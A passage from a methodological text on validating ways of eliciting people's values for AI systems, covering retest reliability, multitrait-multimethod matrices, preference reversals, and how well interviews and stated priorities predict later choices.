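Few AI-oriented methods have been retested. The kidney studies retested paired moral choices, and the memory study retested ten people's comparisons of chatbot replies. The PRISM survey asked participants only once how important various features of an AI system were to them, and the PluriHarms annotators rated each prompt once. Klingefjord and colleagues did not bring their volunteers back for a second interview.

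Interviews are harder to retest, because two cards will never match word for word and someone has to decide whether they state the same value. One solution is to interview the volunteer again a month later, mix her new card with a dozen that other people produced on the same question, and have a judge who knows nothing else about her pick the one that best matches her first card. If the judge does no better than chance, the cards may reflect how the chatbot writes about abortion more than what she values.

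## Asking in a different way: agreement across methods

A retest can't catch a fault that is the same both times. If the interviewing chatbot nudges everyone toward talk of personal choice, it will do so again next month, and the volunteer's two cards will match. To find such a fault, a tester has to measure the same values in a different way.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity at opposite ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Rewording a question, as in the PluriHarms pairs, is near the reliability end.

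They asked for discriminant validity as well as convergent validity, meaning that a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of other things. Both are necessary, because a "tradition" score that rises whenever a person's kindness and ambition scores rise may show only that she tends to agree with questionnaire items.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To check both at once, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other. Suppose a developer scores people on tradition and self-direction, once with the PVQ and once by having a language model analyse their chats, much as *AI and My Values* (2026) did with 20 people. Suppose also that she has used the attenuation formula to remove the effect of random error, and gets these correlations:

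| | Tradition, PVQ | Self-direction, PVQ | Tradition, chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction, PVQ | 0.55 | | |
| Tradition, chats | 0.45 | 0.00 | |
| Self-direction, chats | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Two different values measured by the same method correlate at 0.55, while the same value measured by a questionnaire and from a chat log correlates at 0.45. A person's tradition score on the PVQ therefore predicts her self-direction score on the PVQ better than it predicts her tradition score from the chats, so 0.45 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks on its own.

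A simple model shows how much of each score comes from the method. Let v be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the value and m the share that comes from the method, with v + m = 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the two values themselves. The matrix should then contain

- same value, different methods: v
- different values, same method: m + ρv
- different values, different methods: ρv

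The table gives v = 0.45, ρv = 0 and m = 0.55. The share is the correlation, not its square, because the value influences both scores. A developer who ranked people by their tradition scores would be ranking them more by how they respond to the method than by how much they care about tradition.

The 0.55 is even more of a problem under Schwartz's theory, in which tradition and self-direction conflict, so people who score high on one should tend to score low on the other. A likely cause in the PVQ is that some people call nearly every description "very much like me" and others hardly ever do. In the chat analysis, people who write more may give the model more values to find.

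Researchers often correct for such habits by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, reports correlations for nine symptoms measured by five methods. Centring lowered the average correlation between different symptoms within one method from 0.31 to −0.07, but lowered the correlation for the same symptom across methods only from 0.74 to 0.62. However, centring also makes each person's scores sum to zero. With ten equally variable values, this forces the average correlation between values to be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever the people are like. With only two values, the correlation becomes −1. The developer should therefore centre using the average across the whole PVQ, and shouldn't treat a small negative correlation between centred scores as support for Schwartz's theory.

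Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for a matrix. First, correlations for the same trait across methods should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which they fail to do in the example. Fourth, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. Few of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found in the literature met all four requirements.

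One of those matrices shows what a researcher can miss by using a single method. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes toward their fathers correlated 0.64 with attitudes toward their bosses, which on its own would suggest a general attitude to authority. The researchers also measured these attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. The two methods correlated 0.40 for fathers but −0.10 for bosses. The checklist's low reliability for bosses (0.34) may partly explain the disagreement, but the interview's measure of attitudes toward bosses agreed with nothing on the checklist, so the 0.64 may reflect little more than how people talk in interviews.

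### When two methods contradict each other

Preference reversals are harder to blame on a noisy measure than a low correlation is. Before the casino experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found the same pattern in the laboratory, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In each of six pairs of bets, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and the long shot a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Reversals in the opposite direction were rare, and 83% of the students never made one.

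Lichtenstein and Slovic then checked whether careless answers could produce this pattern. Across all pairs, the answers fell out as follows:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | a = 0.085 | b = 0.425 |
| Chose the long shot | c = 0.031 | d = 0.459 |

Suppose that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and that random errors sometimes flip the choice and sometimes flip the order of the prices. Whatever the two error rates are, it follows that

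p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

The table gives a value of about 0.29 for p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The closest possible value is therefore 0.25, at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was nearly 14 times as common as the other.

A retest would not have revealed the conflict either, because answers can be stable within each method and still contradict each other across methods. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He had also priced the long shot higher all three times, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 each time for the safe bet.

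Pricing and choosing may both be flawed, because each seems to lead people to neglect something a gambler ought to care about. The problem is more obvious with pricing, where people rely heavily on the amount they could win. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked another group for buying prices instead of selling prices, the overpricing of long shots disappeared and reversals became less frequent. But that experiment also gave reason to doubt choices. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one, yet the size of the winnings made no difference to their choices. Their prices depended on the winnings but not on the losses.

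The other possibility is that no single preference exists for either method to find. In a third experiment, students played the bets for money, and Lichtenstein and Slovic afterwards tried to talk 11 who had reversed into changing their answers. Six changed at least one after a little persuasion. Another three did so only when the experimenter showed them how she could exploit their answers. She could have sold the student above the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet he liked better, and bought that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 points poorer. The last two refused and insisted that their answers expressed their true feelings. These interviews can't settle whether the students had a single preference, because the experimenter pressed harder and harder, and those who changed their answers may have yielded to her instead of discovering what they preferred.

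Campbell and Fiske listed the same possibilities for any trait on which two methods disagree: neither method measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing and people respond differently in each setting. A third method helps to decide among these. If one method is faulty, the other two should agree. If people have no single preference, all three are likely to disagree, in ways that depend on the question's format.

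Ratings of chatbot replies can conflict in a similar way. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored replies from 1 to 7, either one at a time or side by side. The two sets of scores ranked a pair of replies differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these differences may be ties in one format and narrow preferences in the other, but a developer would still train toward a different ranking depending on which set they used.

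### Reading values from what people write

Text that people have already written is an attractive source for developers, because nobody has to fill in a form. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, built a tool for reading values from it, which they call Generative Psychometrics for Values. One language model breaks a text into short statements about its author. A second model judges which values each statement concerns and scores it on each of them as

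P(statement supports the value) − P(statement opposes the value).

The author's score for a value is the average over all the relevant statements.

Ye and colleagues applied the tool to 791 blogs and compared the scores with those from the Personal Values Dictionary, an older tool that counts words associated with each value. The bloggers did not fill in a questionnaire, so the comparison can't show whether the tool agrees with how people describe their own values.

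The two tools barely agreed. Correlations between their scores for the same value ranged from 0.0004 for power to 0.14 for achievement, and averaged 0.07. Ye and colleagues concede that the correlations are not strong but count them as support because most have the sign that theory predicts. The matrix does poorly by Campbell and Fiske's requirements. Only benevolence and achievement correlate more highly with themselves across the two tools than with any other value. Security, conformity and stimulation correlate as highly with another value as with themselves, and the remaining five correlate more highly with another value. The dictionary's score for universalism, for example, correlates 0.03 with the new tool's score for universalism and 0.13 with its score for stimulation, which is not a neighbouring value in Schwartz's theory.

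The dictionary may be the weaker of the two methods. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which it counts the word "money" toward power, although the writer had found the money and handed it to a police officer. If the dictionary is that crude, its disagreement with the new tool is weak evidence against the tool, and agreement would also have been weak evidence for it.

Ye and colleagues also report that 86.6% of individual statements point the same way as their author's overall score, and treat this as evidence of stability. But most authors favour the same values. Assuming that everybody opposes conformity and supports the other nine values would give the right direction for 84.5% of the statements in their data. The 86.6% figure is therefore very weak evidence that the tool can tell one person from another.

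Personality researchers have made the questionnaire comparison that is missing here. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* found that traits two models inferred from Facebook posts correlated only 0.18 to 0.31 with people's self-reports. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, model ratings of diaries correlated 0.42 on average with the writers' own symptom ratings for the same days, and 0.28 with a questionnaire from the start of the study. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 between a questionnaire and a chatbot conversation designed to assess personality.

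These studies used different people and traits, but agreement seems to be higher when the text is closer to a self-report. Discriminant validity was a problem even for the chatbot conversations. Their conscientiousness scores correlated 0.42 with the questionnaire's but grouped with extraversion in a cluster analysis, perhaps because people who talk readily to a chatbot come across as organised.

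### Questionnaires and practical dilemmas

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people the 40-item PVQ, a values questionnaire, and then asked them to choose actions in about 110 practical dilemmas. The dilemmas came from their dataset VALACT-15K, which contains 3,000 posts by Reddit users seeking advice. For each post, language models wrote sets of four possible actions, with each action in a set expressing a different Schwartz value. Huang and colleagues recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks.

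Five scenarios appeared twice with the options in a different order, and participants chose the same action 69.4% of the time. Guessing among four options would give 25% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.59. The repeats came in a single session, so this result doesn't measure stability over weeks. It suggests that individual choices were noisy, although each person's scores pool many choices and should be steadier than any one of them.

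Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between questionnaire scores and scenario choices, and describe it as a gap between knowing and acting. They appear to have correlated the group's mean questionnaire score for each of the ten values with how often the group chose that value. With only ten pairs of numbers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The reported correlation also reflects only whether the group ranks the values in the same order on both instruments. A developer who wants to represent individuals needs to know whether people who score higher than others on tradition also choose traditional actions more often, which is the comparison made in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

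The study's results do suggest a large method effect. Ten language models took both tests. Their average questionnaire profile correlated 0.91 with the human average, and on the scenarios the correlation between models and humans was 0.99. People's questionnaire answers were therefore much closer to the models' questionnaire answers than to their own choices in the scenarios.

One likely reason is that some of the actions are better advice than others. In one post, a parent complains that an ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. Proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement is sensible whatever the parent values, while reminding him of the family's traditions would seem odd even to many traditional people. A fairer test would offer participants actions that other people had already rated as about equally sensible.

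### A questionnaire about perceived alignment

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire about how far users feel that an AI system understands and acts on their values. Its two parts cover "value understanding", such as whether the system knows why the user prefers a certain action, and "value manifestation", such as whether the system led the user away from what she wanted. A developer could use the questionnaire to check a system built on elicited values, though it does not measure the values themselves.

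Hegemann and colleagues tested the new scale's convergent and discriminant validity by having 225 people watch or read about an AI system and complete the scale along with three established ones.

| Established scale | Expected correlation | Value understanding | Value manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | positive | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Creepiness of the system | negative | −0.45 | −0.54 |
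| General liking for technology | near zero | 0.11 | 0.17 |

They also calculated the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between the items of two scales by the average correlation among items within each scale. A ratio near 1 would mean that the data can't distinguish the two scales. The highest ratio was 0.76, between value manifestation and the part of the trust scale about reliability and competence, which is below the usual limit of 0.85.

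These results fit the predictions, but people filled in all of the scales as questionnaires in one sitting. Someone in a generous mood would rate the system highly on both trust and alignment. Trust is also a related concept rather than a second measure of perceived alignment, so the study contains no convergent test in Campbell and Fiske's full sense.

The wording of the items raises another doubt. All eight value-understanding items are positive statements, and all five value-manifestation items are negative statements scored in reverse. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on the positive items and low on the reversed ones, which can make one attitude look like two. Hegemann and colleagues could check this by adding negative items about understanding and positive items about manifestation.

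The known-groups check is better evidence, because it depends on what the system did. Researchers compare groups that should differ and see whether their scores do. Hegemann and colleagues randomly assigned 658 people to see either a careful or a risky left turn by a self-driving car, or a travel chatbot that either planned a budget trip to London, England, or mistook the destination for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Scores for value manifestation were 0.81 standard deviations higher for the careful car and 0.96 higher for the better chatbot. For value understanding, the differences were 0.24 and 0.45. These unequal differences also suggest that the two parts don't just measure the same attitude in different words. But users might mark down a chatbot that gets the destination wrong for incompetence, without thinking that it has different values. A sharper comparison would use a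 competent system that pursues the wrong priority, such as one that finds an excellent hotel at three times the budget.

Hegemann and colleagues did not run a retest because, they argue, perceived alignment depends on the interaction and is not a stable trait of the person. That is a good reason not to expect the same score after another month of using a system, but researchers could still show people the same recording of a left turn again a week later. If their ratings changed a great deal, the scale would be too noisy to compare two systems on a small sample.

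### Why agreement can mislead

Two methods can agree because they share a mistake. Campbell and Fiske discuss a study in which staff, teammates and the participants themselves rated clinical psychologists on 22 traits. For assertiveness, staff and teammates agreed at 0.71, while each group's agreement with the self-ratings was below 0.50. But the staff had access to the teammates' ratings when they made their own. (Both sets were also averages over three judges, which would have raised their agreement in any case.)

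Methods that use language models are especially prone to this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, particularly if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies correlated 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If k judges have equally large errors that correlate at ρ, together they are worth

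k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Three judges with ρ = 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and three with ρ = 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Forecasts are not values, and models may share more or less error when they read a chat log. The calculation does show why a developer shouldn't count three models as three witnesses.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 language models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire, then had people and other language models rate samples of the models' writing. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the ratings by language models but only 0.18 with the ratings by people. A researcher who used only the language-model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference between the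 two correlations was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras calls the pattern only suggestive, because 25 models were too few to rule out a single common factor behind all three sets of scores.

The matrix can expose some kinds of shared bias. If two methods both give fluent writers higher scores on every value, scores for different values will also correlate across the methods. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend checking how far the correlations for the same value exceed the correlations for different values. A correlation of 0.70 for the same value is unimpressive if different values correlate at 0.60 across the same two methods.

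But the matrix can't reveal a bias that affects only one value. Suppose a language model scores informal, joking prose as a sign of self-direction, both when it interviews people and when it reads their old chats. The two self-direction scores will agree closely, the tradition scores will be unaffected, and the matrix will look excellent. Only a method that doesn't rely on the model, such as having trained people code the same chats, would reveal the mistake.

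People tend to bring the same habits to different questionnaires, such as agreeing with most statements, avoiding the ends of the scale and giving answers that sound good. The resulting biases can carry over into AI benchmarks. *Value Portrait* (2025) links test items to values according to how people's responses to the items correlate with their scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). This treats the PVQ as the standard for what people value, although it is itself a fallible method.

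### How different the methods need to be

Campbell and Fiske's standard is that a researcher should have no prior reason to believe that two methods share sources of error. Where this standard can't be met, they advise varying the data source, setting, observers and scoring as much as possible. A tester can name the most likely mistake in one method and ask whether the other would repeat it.

| Pair of methods | Mistakes they could share | What agreement would show |
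|---|---|---|
| PVQ and another values questionnaire | a flattering self-image, habits with rating scales | the exact wording matters little |
| Chatbot interview and analysis of old chats by the same model | the model's misreadings | the model reads the person consistently |
| Chatbot interview and human coding of old chats | how the person presents herself to chatbots | the model's scoring did not create the result |
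| Chatbot interview and ratings by a close friend | an image that the person projects to everyone | the value is visible outside the interview |

According to Campbell and Fiske, two clearly distinct methods are enough to establish convergence. Discriminant validity can never be fully established, because a researcher can only show that a measure differs from the traits she included. They suggest including at least two traits that ought to be unrelated. It also makes sense to include the value that people are most likely to confuse with the one of interest. For the volunteer's card about letting people choose for themselves, that might be a wish to avoid conflict, since either could lead her to favour a reply that takes no side.

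The methods must still measure the same thing. A PVQ score for self-direction concerns a person's life in general, while the card concerns advice about an abortion, so the two could disagree even if both were accurate. It would be better to compare the card with an interview in which a human interviewer discusses the same girl's question with the volunteer. Coders who have not seen the card would then decide what the volunteer thought mattered.

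## Comparing the result with later choices

If the volunteer's card states what she cares about, someone who has read it should guess her next choices better than someone who hasn't. This is the idea behind predictive validity. Of the five tests, it is the most like grading against an answer key, because her choices are recorded and nobody has to decide whether two cards express the same value. The hard part is deciding how good the guesses need to be, since a language model can predict many of a person's answers without knowing anything about them.

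### Setting a floor and a ceiling

The tester first sets some of the volunteer's choices aside. For the abortion card, she could show the volunteer 40 new pairs of chatbot replies to other people with other problems and record which reply the volunteer prefers in each pair. A model then reads the card and predicts those 40 preferences without seeing them.

The new questions must not repeat the old ones, or the model can look up the answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

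The method should predict the volunteer's choices more accurately than each of three baselines that don't use her elicited record. The first is to predict that she will choose whatever most other participants chose. The second is the same model with no information about her. The third is the same model with a stranger's card, since any thoughtful card might steer a model toward popular replies.

The ceiling is the retest rate. The volunteer judges the same 40 pairs again two weeks later, and the tester counts how often she gives the same answer.

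Researchers often report only the model's accuracy divided by the retest rate, which they call normalised accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, explain that a value of 1.0 means the model matches the participant's own consistency. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and people repeat 80% of their answers. Normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%, which sounds close to perfect. But if the majority answer is already right 65% of the time, it has a normalised accuracy of 81% without any elicitation at all. A fairer summary is the share of the room between floor and ceiling that the method gained. With a for the model's accuracy, f for the floor and c for the retest rate, this is

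(a − f) / (c − f) = (0.70 − 0.65) / (0.80 − 0.65) = 1/3.

Forty choices are too few to judge the method on one person. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, which is nearly half the room for improvement in this example. The tester therefore has to average over many people.

A model's accuracy can also exceed the retest rate. The 68% retest rate in the study of chatbot memory, for example, fits either mild preferences on every pair or firm views on some pairs and random choices on the rest. In the first case, a model that always named the preferred reply would be right 80% of the time. In the second, no model could do better than 68% in the long run. In an early version of the simulations that Park and colleagues built, accuracy on a question about whether the participant's mother had worked was 97%, or 105% of the retest rate, presumably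 because some participants answered wrongly on one of the two occasions.

### What two-hour interviews predict

Park and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of whether an interview can predict what people later say and do. In the study, 1,052 American adults talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script about their lives and their views on society and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

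The study became known for the claim that its simulations, first built with GPT-4o, were 85% as accurate as people's own retests. The researchers have since rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, which is about four points more accurate on the survey. For each participant, the model read one kind of information and predicted the person's answers to 150 survey questions. The majority answer matched the participant's answer 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when retested.

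| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Share of the retest rate | Share of the room above the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Always guessing the majority answer would score 75% in the third column, so the score for demographics there is less impressive than it looks. The last column separates the methods much more clearly. Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics gave almost none of the possible improvement over that baseline, while two hours of conversation gave half of it.

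That is good evidence that the interviews contained information about particular people, though much of it may not concern values. The survey covers facts as well as opinions. The GPT-4o simulations were right 97% of the time about marital status, 79% about whether a woman should be able to get an abortion for any reason, and 55% about confidence in Congress. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Someone testing a method for eliciting values should calculate the gain on the opinion questions separately.

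In the economic games, the interviews didn't improve predictions at all. Participants decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with another player, or how much to entrust to someone who might not return it. The researchers measured error as the average distance between the predicted and the actual choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average gave an error of 0.28. The simulations scored 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers combined. Using participants' own retest choices as the prediction gave 0.21, so people were consistent enough for better predictions to be possible.

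The model may be part of the problem. With no information about a person, it entrusted half the money to the other player, and adding the interviews hardly changed that. But the researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices in the same games. It did about as well with demographics alone (0.25) as with interviews and survey answers (0.24), and in both cases it made the same prediction for nearly everyone. The interviews may have contained little information about how people would play.

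### The average answer as a floor

A developer can take a retest ceiling from published data instead of measuring one. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. The last of its four survey waves repeated 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on biased judgment and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The ceilings apply only to those 88 questions, so they are of limited use for a study of moral dilemmas. The dataset is more useful as an example of how much depends on the floor.

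Toubia and colleagues gave a language model each person's answers to some questions and had it answer others as that person's "digital twin". An exact match scored 100%, the opposite end of the scale scored 0%, and answers in between got partial credit. When people answered the same questions again, they reproduced their own answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins scored 71.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins' score was 88% of the people's retest score, and it closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and the retest score.

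Random guessing is easy to beat on this measure. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale. A random guess then scores 60% on average, while anyone who always guesses 3 scores 70% without knowing a thing about the respondents. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, recalculated the scores with a stricter floor, the average answer of the other participants. It scored 75.6%, against 72.7% for the twins and 81.6% for the retest. Measured from this floor, the twins' share of the room is

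(72.7 − 75.6) / (81.6 − 75.6) = −48%.

Predicting the average answer for everyone was also more accurate than using the language models in the other three datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

The twins' predictions still captured some of the differences between individuals. To measure this, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the prediction, then correlated the remainders. In a second dataset with participants from the same pool, the predictions explained 4.4% of the variation in how people departed from the average. When the researchers shuffled the predictions among participants, they explained at most 0.04%, so the model was using information specific to each person.

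In Twin-2K-500, the twins explained 5.3% of the variation in people's departures from the average. These departures correlated 0.61 between the two occasions, so about 61% of the variation was stable, and a perfect model could have explained all of that. (A person's first answers explain only 0.61² = 37% of the variation in the second, because both sets contain noise.) The twins therefore explained 5.3 / 61.2 = 9% of the stable variation.

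The result was better on questions close to values. For ten questions about which policies people supported, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable differences that were specific to each question. For 29 questions on other subjects, it recovered less than 1%. The twins' information included party and ideology, so they may have predicted policy views from those, as a pollster would.

### Predicting moral judgments

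An earlier experiment, reported in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a language model could learn someone's preferences, including moral views, in five minutes. GPT-4 questioned people and then predicted their answers to new cases, an approach called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles people would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences.

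On the bread question, GPT-4 predicted people's judgments better after questioning them than before. Its predictions were not significantly better than those it made from paragraphs people had written themselves, but with only 20 to 30 people per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The main score was the average probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. This score can rise when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose GPT-4 picks the right answer in 70% of cases. If it gives each pick a probability of 0.6, it scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If it gives the same picks a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.66. Li, Tamkin and colleagues also calculated a score based on yes-or-no predictions, which is better for comparing a model before and after an interview.

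They checked whether the interview itself had changed people's views, which could have made the later answers easier to predict, and other testers should do the same. They found no sign of this, since people who had talked with GPT-4 judged the test cases in much the same way as people who had only written a paragraph.

#### An hour's interview and 25 dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, used a longer interview and a harder prediction task. A language model asked 46 adults ten questions on themes such as fears, relationships and conflicts between values, then three to five follow-up questions about their written answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas adapted from well-known experiments, including versions of the trolley problem and decisions about dividing money, and GPT-5 predicted their responses.

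| What GPT-5 knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.392 |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 0.395 |
| Full transcript | 0.400 |
| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| *Majority answer, for comparison* | *0.407* |

Giving GPT-5 the transcript improved its performance by less than one point over giving it no information, and a gain of more than about four points would be hard to reconcile with the data. Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than four fixed questions that 26 of the participants also answered. Su and colleagues note that a larger preregistered study by Yuting Deng and colleagues also found no advantage for adaptive AI interviews over fixed questionnaires when predicting ratings in market research.

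#### Two audits of the transcripts

A wrong prediction can mean that the transcript lacked the necessary information or that GPT-5 failed to use it. To find out which, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the transcripts twice, using the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas.

In the first audit, Claude saw the participant's answer, GPT-5's prediction and the reasons GPT-5 gave. For 85% of the 453 wrong predictions, Claude found nothing in the transcript that favoured the participant's choice over the alternatives. In 4% GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage, in another 4% it had failed to combine several passages, and in 7% it had found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion. Claude's instructions also placed in the 85% group any case where the transcript supported GPT-5's wrong answer at least as well as the right one, and any case where the interview had recorded the participant's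 values but the participant's choice contradicted them.

An auditor who knows the right answer can also find support for it in almost anything. Claude found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions, compared with 15% of the wrong ones. So in the second audit, Claude saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas. It found relevant evidence in 52% of cases, but the evidence favoured the participant's actual choice in only 35% of those. Predicting the majority answer would have been more accurate, since it was right in 48% of the same cases.

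A model from a different company repeated both audits and reached similar conclusions. No human checked either set of judgments. But the second audit doesn't depend much on anyone's opinion of what counts as evidence, because the researchers could score Claude's reading against what people chose.

#### Personality and decisions

The same transcripts were more useful for guessing personality. GPT-5 identified the participant's Myers-Briggs type within two guesses 54% of the time when it had the follow-up answers as well as the ten main answers, up from 33% with the main answers alone. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit people's traits but not the rules they use to make decisions.

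The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The gain could plausibly be from 4 to 39 points, and there was almost no gain on the Big Five, the personality test psychologists use most, where the share of traits correctly classified as high or low rose from 60% to 62%. The personality scores also lack a baseline showing how well GPT-5 would do without a transcript. If a few Myers-Briggs types were common among these participants, it could have guessed many of them correctly without one.

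### Why the two interview studies disagree

Interviews achieved half of the possible improvement in one study and none in the other. The difference in interview length probably explains little of this. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text, about 24 minutes of interview, still achieved 39% of the possible improvement, so the hour-long interviews in the other study should have achieved some.

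The choice of baseline doesn't explain the disagreement between the studies either. Compared with the majority answer, the interviews did ten points better in one study and a fraction of a point worse in the other.

The kind of question is a better explanation. People who describe their lives for two hours will mention their marriage, job, church and politics, so the interview already covers much of what a survey on those subjects asks. Few people will mention what they'd do if a friend kept cancelling plans, and a general remark about loyalty fits several answers. The economic games support this explanation, because the same interviews with the same participants produced no gain there. The contrast in Twin-2K-500 between policy questions and everything else also supports it.

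Su and colleagues did not ask anyone the same dilemma twice, so the ceiling on a model's accuracy is unknown. When Huang and colleagues repeated practical dilemmas within a session, people gave the same answer 69% of the time. If Su and colleagues' participants were equally consistent, a model could outperform one with no information by at most about 30 points, and the largest plausible gain of four points would be about a seventh of that. If they would have repeated only 45% of their answers, the maximum would be under six points, and a four-point gain would be most of it.

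The closest thing to a retest was five pairs of dilemmas, each pair posing the same trade-off in two different settings. Participants took the same side in both only 33% of the time. With the options available, random answers would have matched about 29% of the time. Changing the setting may have changed what was at stake, so people could have had good reasons to switch sides. But if answers to such dilemmas are this unstable, no interview could predict them, and the problem would be the dilemmas rather than the interview. Asking the same people both sets of questions twice would show whether the answers are that unstable.

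### Stated priorities and ratings of AI replies

Many AI developers elicit preferences with less effort than this, by asking users to describe how they want a chatbot to behave. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) tested whether such statements predict which replies people reward. It used the PRISM data, in which 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities were to them, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity, and then scored 29,347 replies.

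If stated priorities matter, people who rank a quality highly should reward it more. Chen and colleagues let the weight that person i gives to quality k be

βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ,

where βₖ is the average weight, Sᵢₖ is how highly the person ranked that quality relative to the others, and γₖ is the extra weight that goes with a higher ranking. They first measured each quality from the text, for instance by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. The average γ was then 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

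The text measures may have been the problem, since participants did not see replies with more cautionary phrases as safer. So the researchers also scored each language model by how other participants had perceived its replies. With these scores, the average γ rose to 0.85. People who cared most about accuracy did tend to give higher ratings to the models that others found accurate.

An effect of that size is too small to help much in predicting individual choices. A model that used no personal information correctly predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities changed this by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on how the researchers used them. Adding people's comments on replies in their other conversations, including requests for shorter or longer answers, raised accuracy by 0.13 points. Replacing the basic model with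 a better one that also used no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues had a median of only six conversations per person, too few to estimate anyone's tastes accurately, and PRISM contains no retest that could be used to calculate a ceiling. They also describe a follow-up, PRISM-X, in which researchers brought back 530 of the participants two years later and trained models on each person's own preferences. Those models were only slightly better than one trained on everybody's. For now, a developer who asks users to rank "accurate", "safe" and "creative" has little reason to expect the rankings to improve predictions of which replies those users prefer.

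### Whether choices are a fair standard

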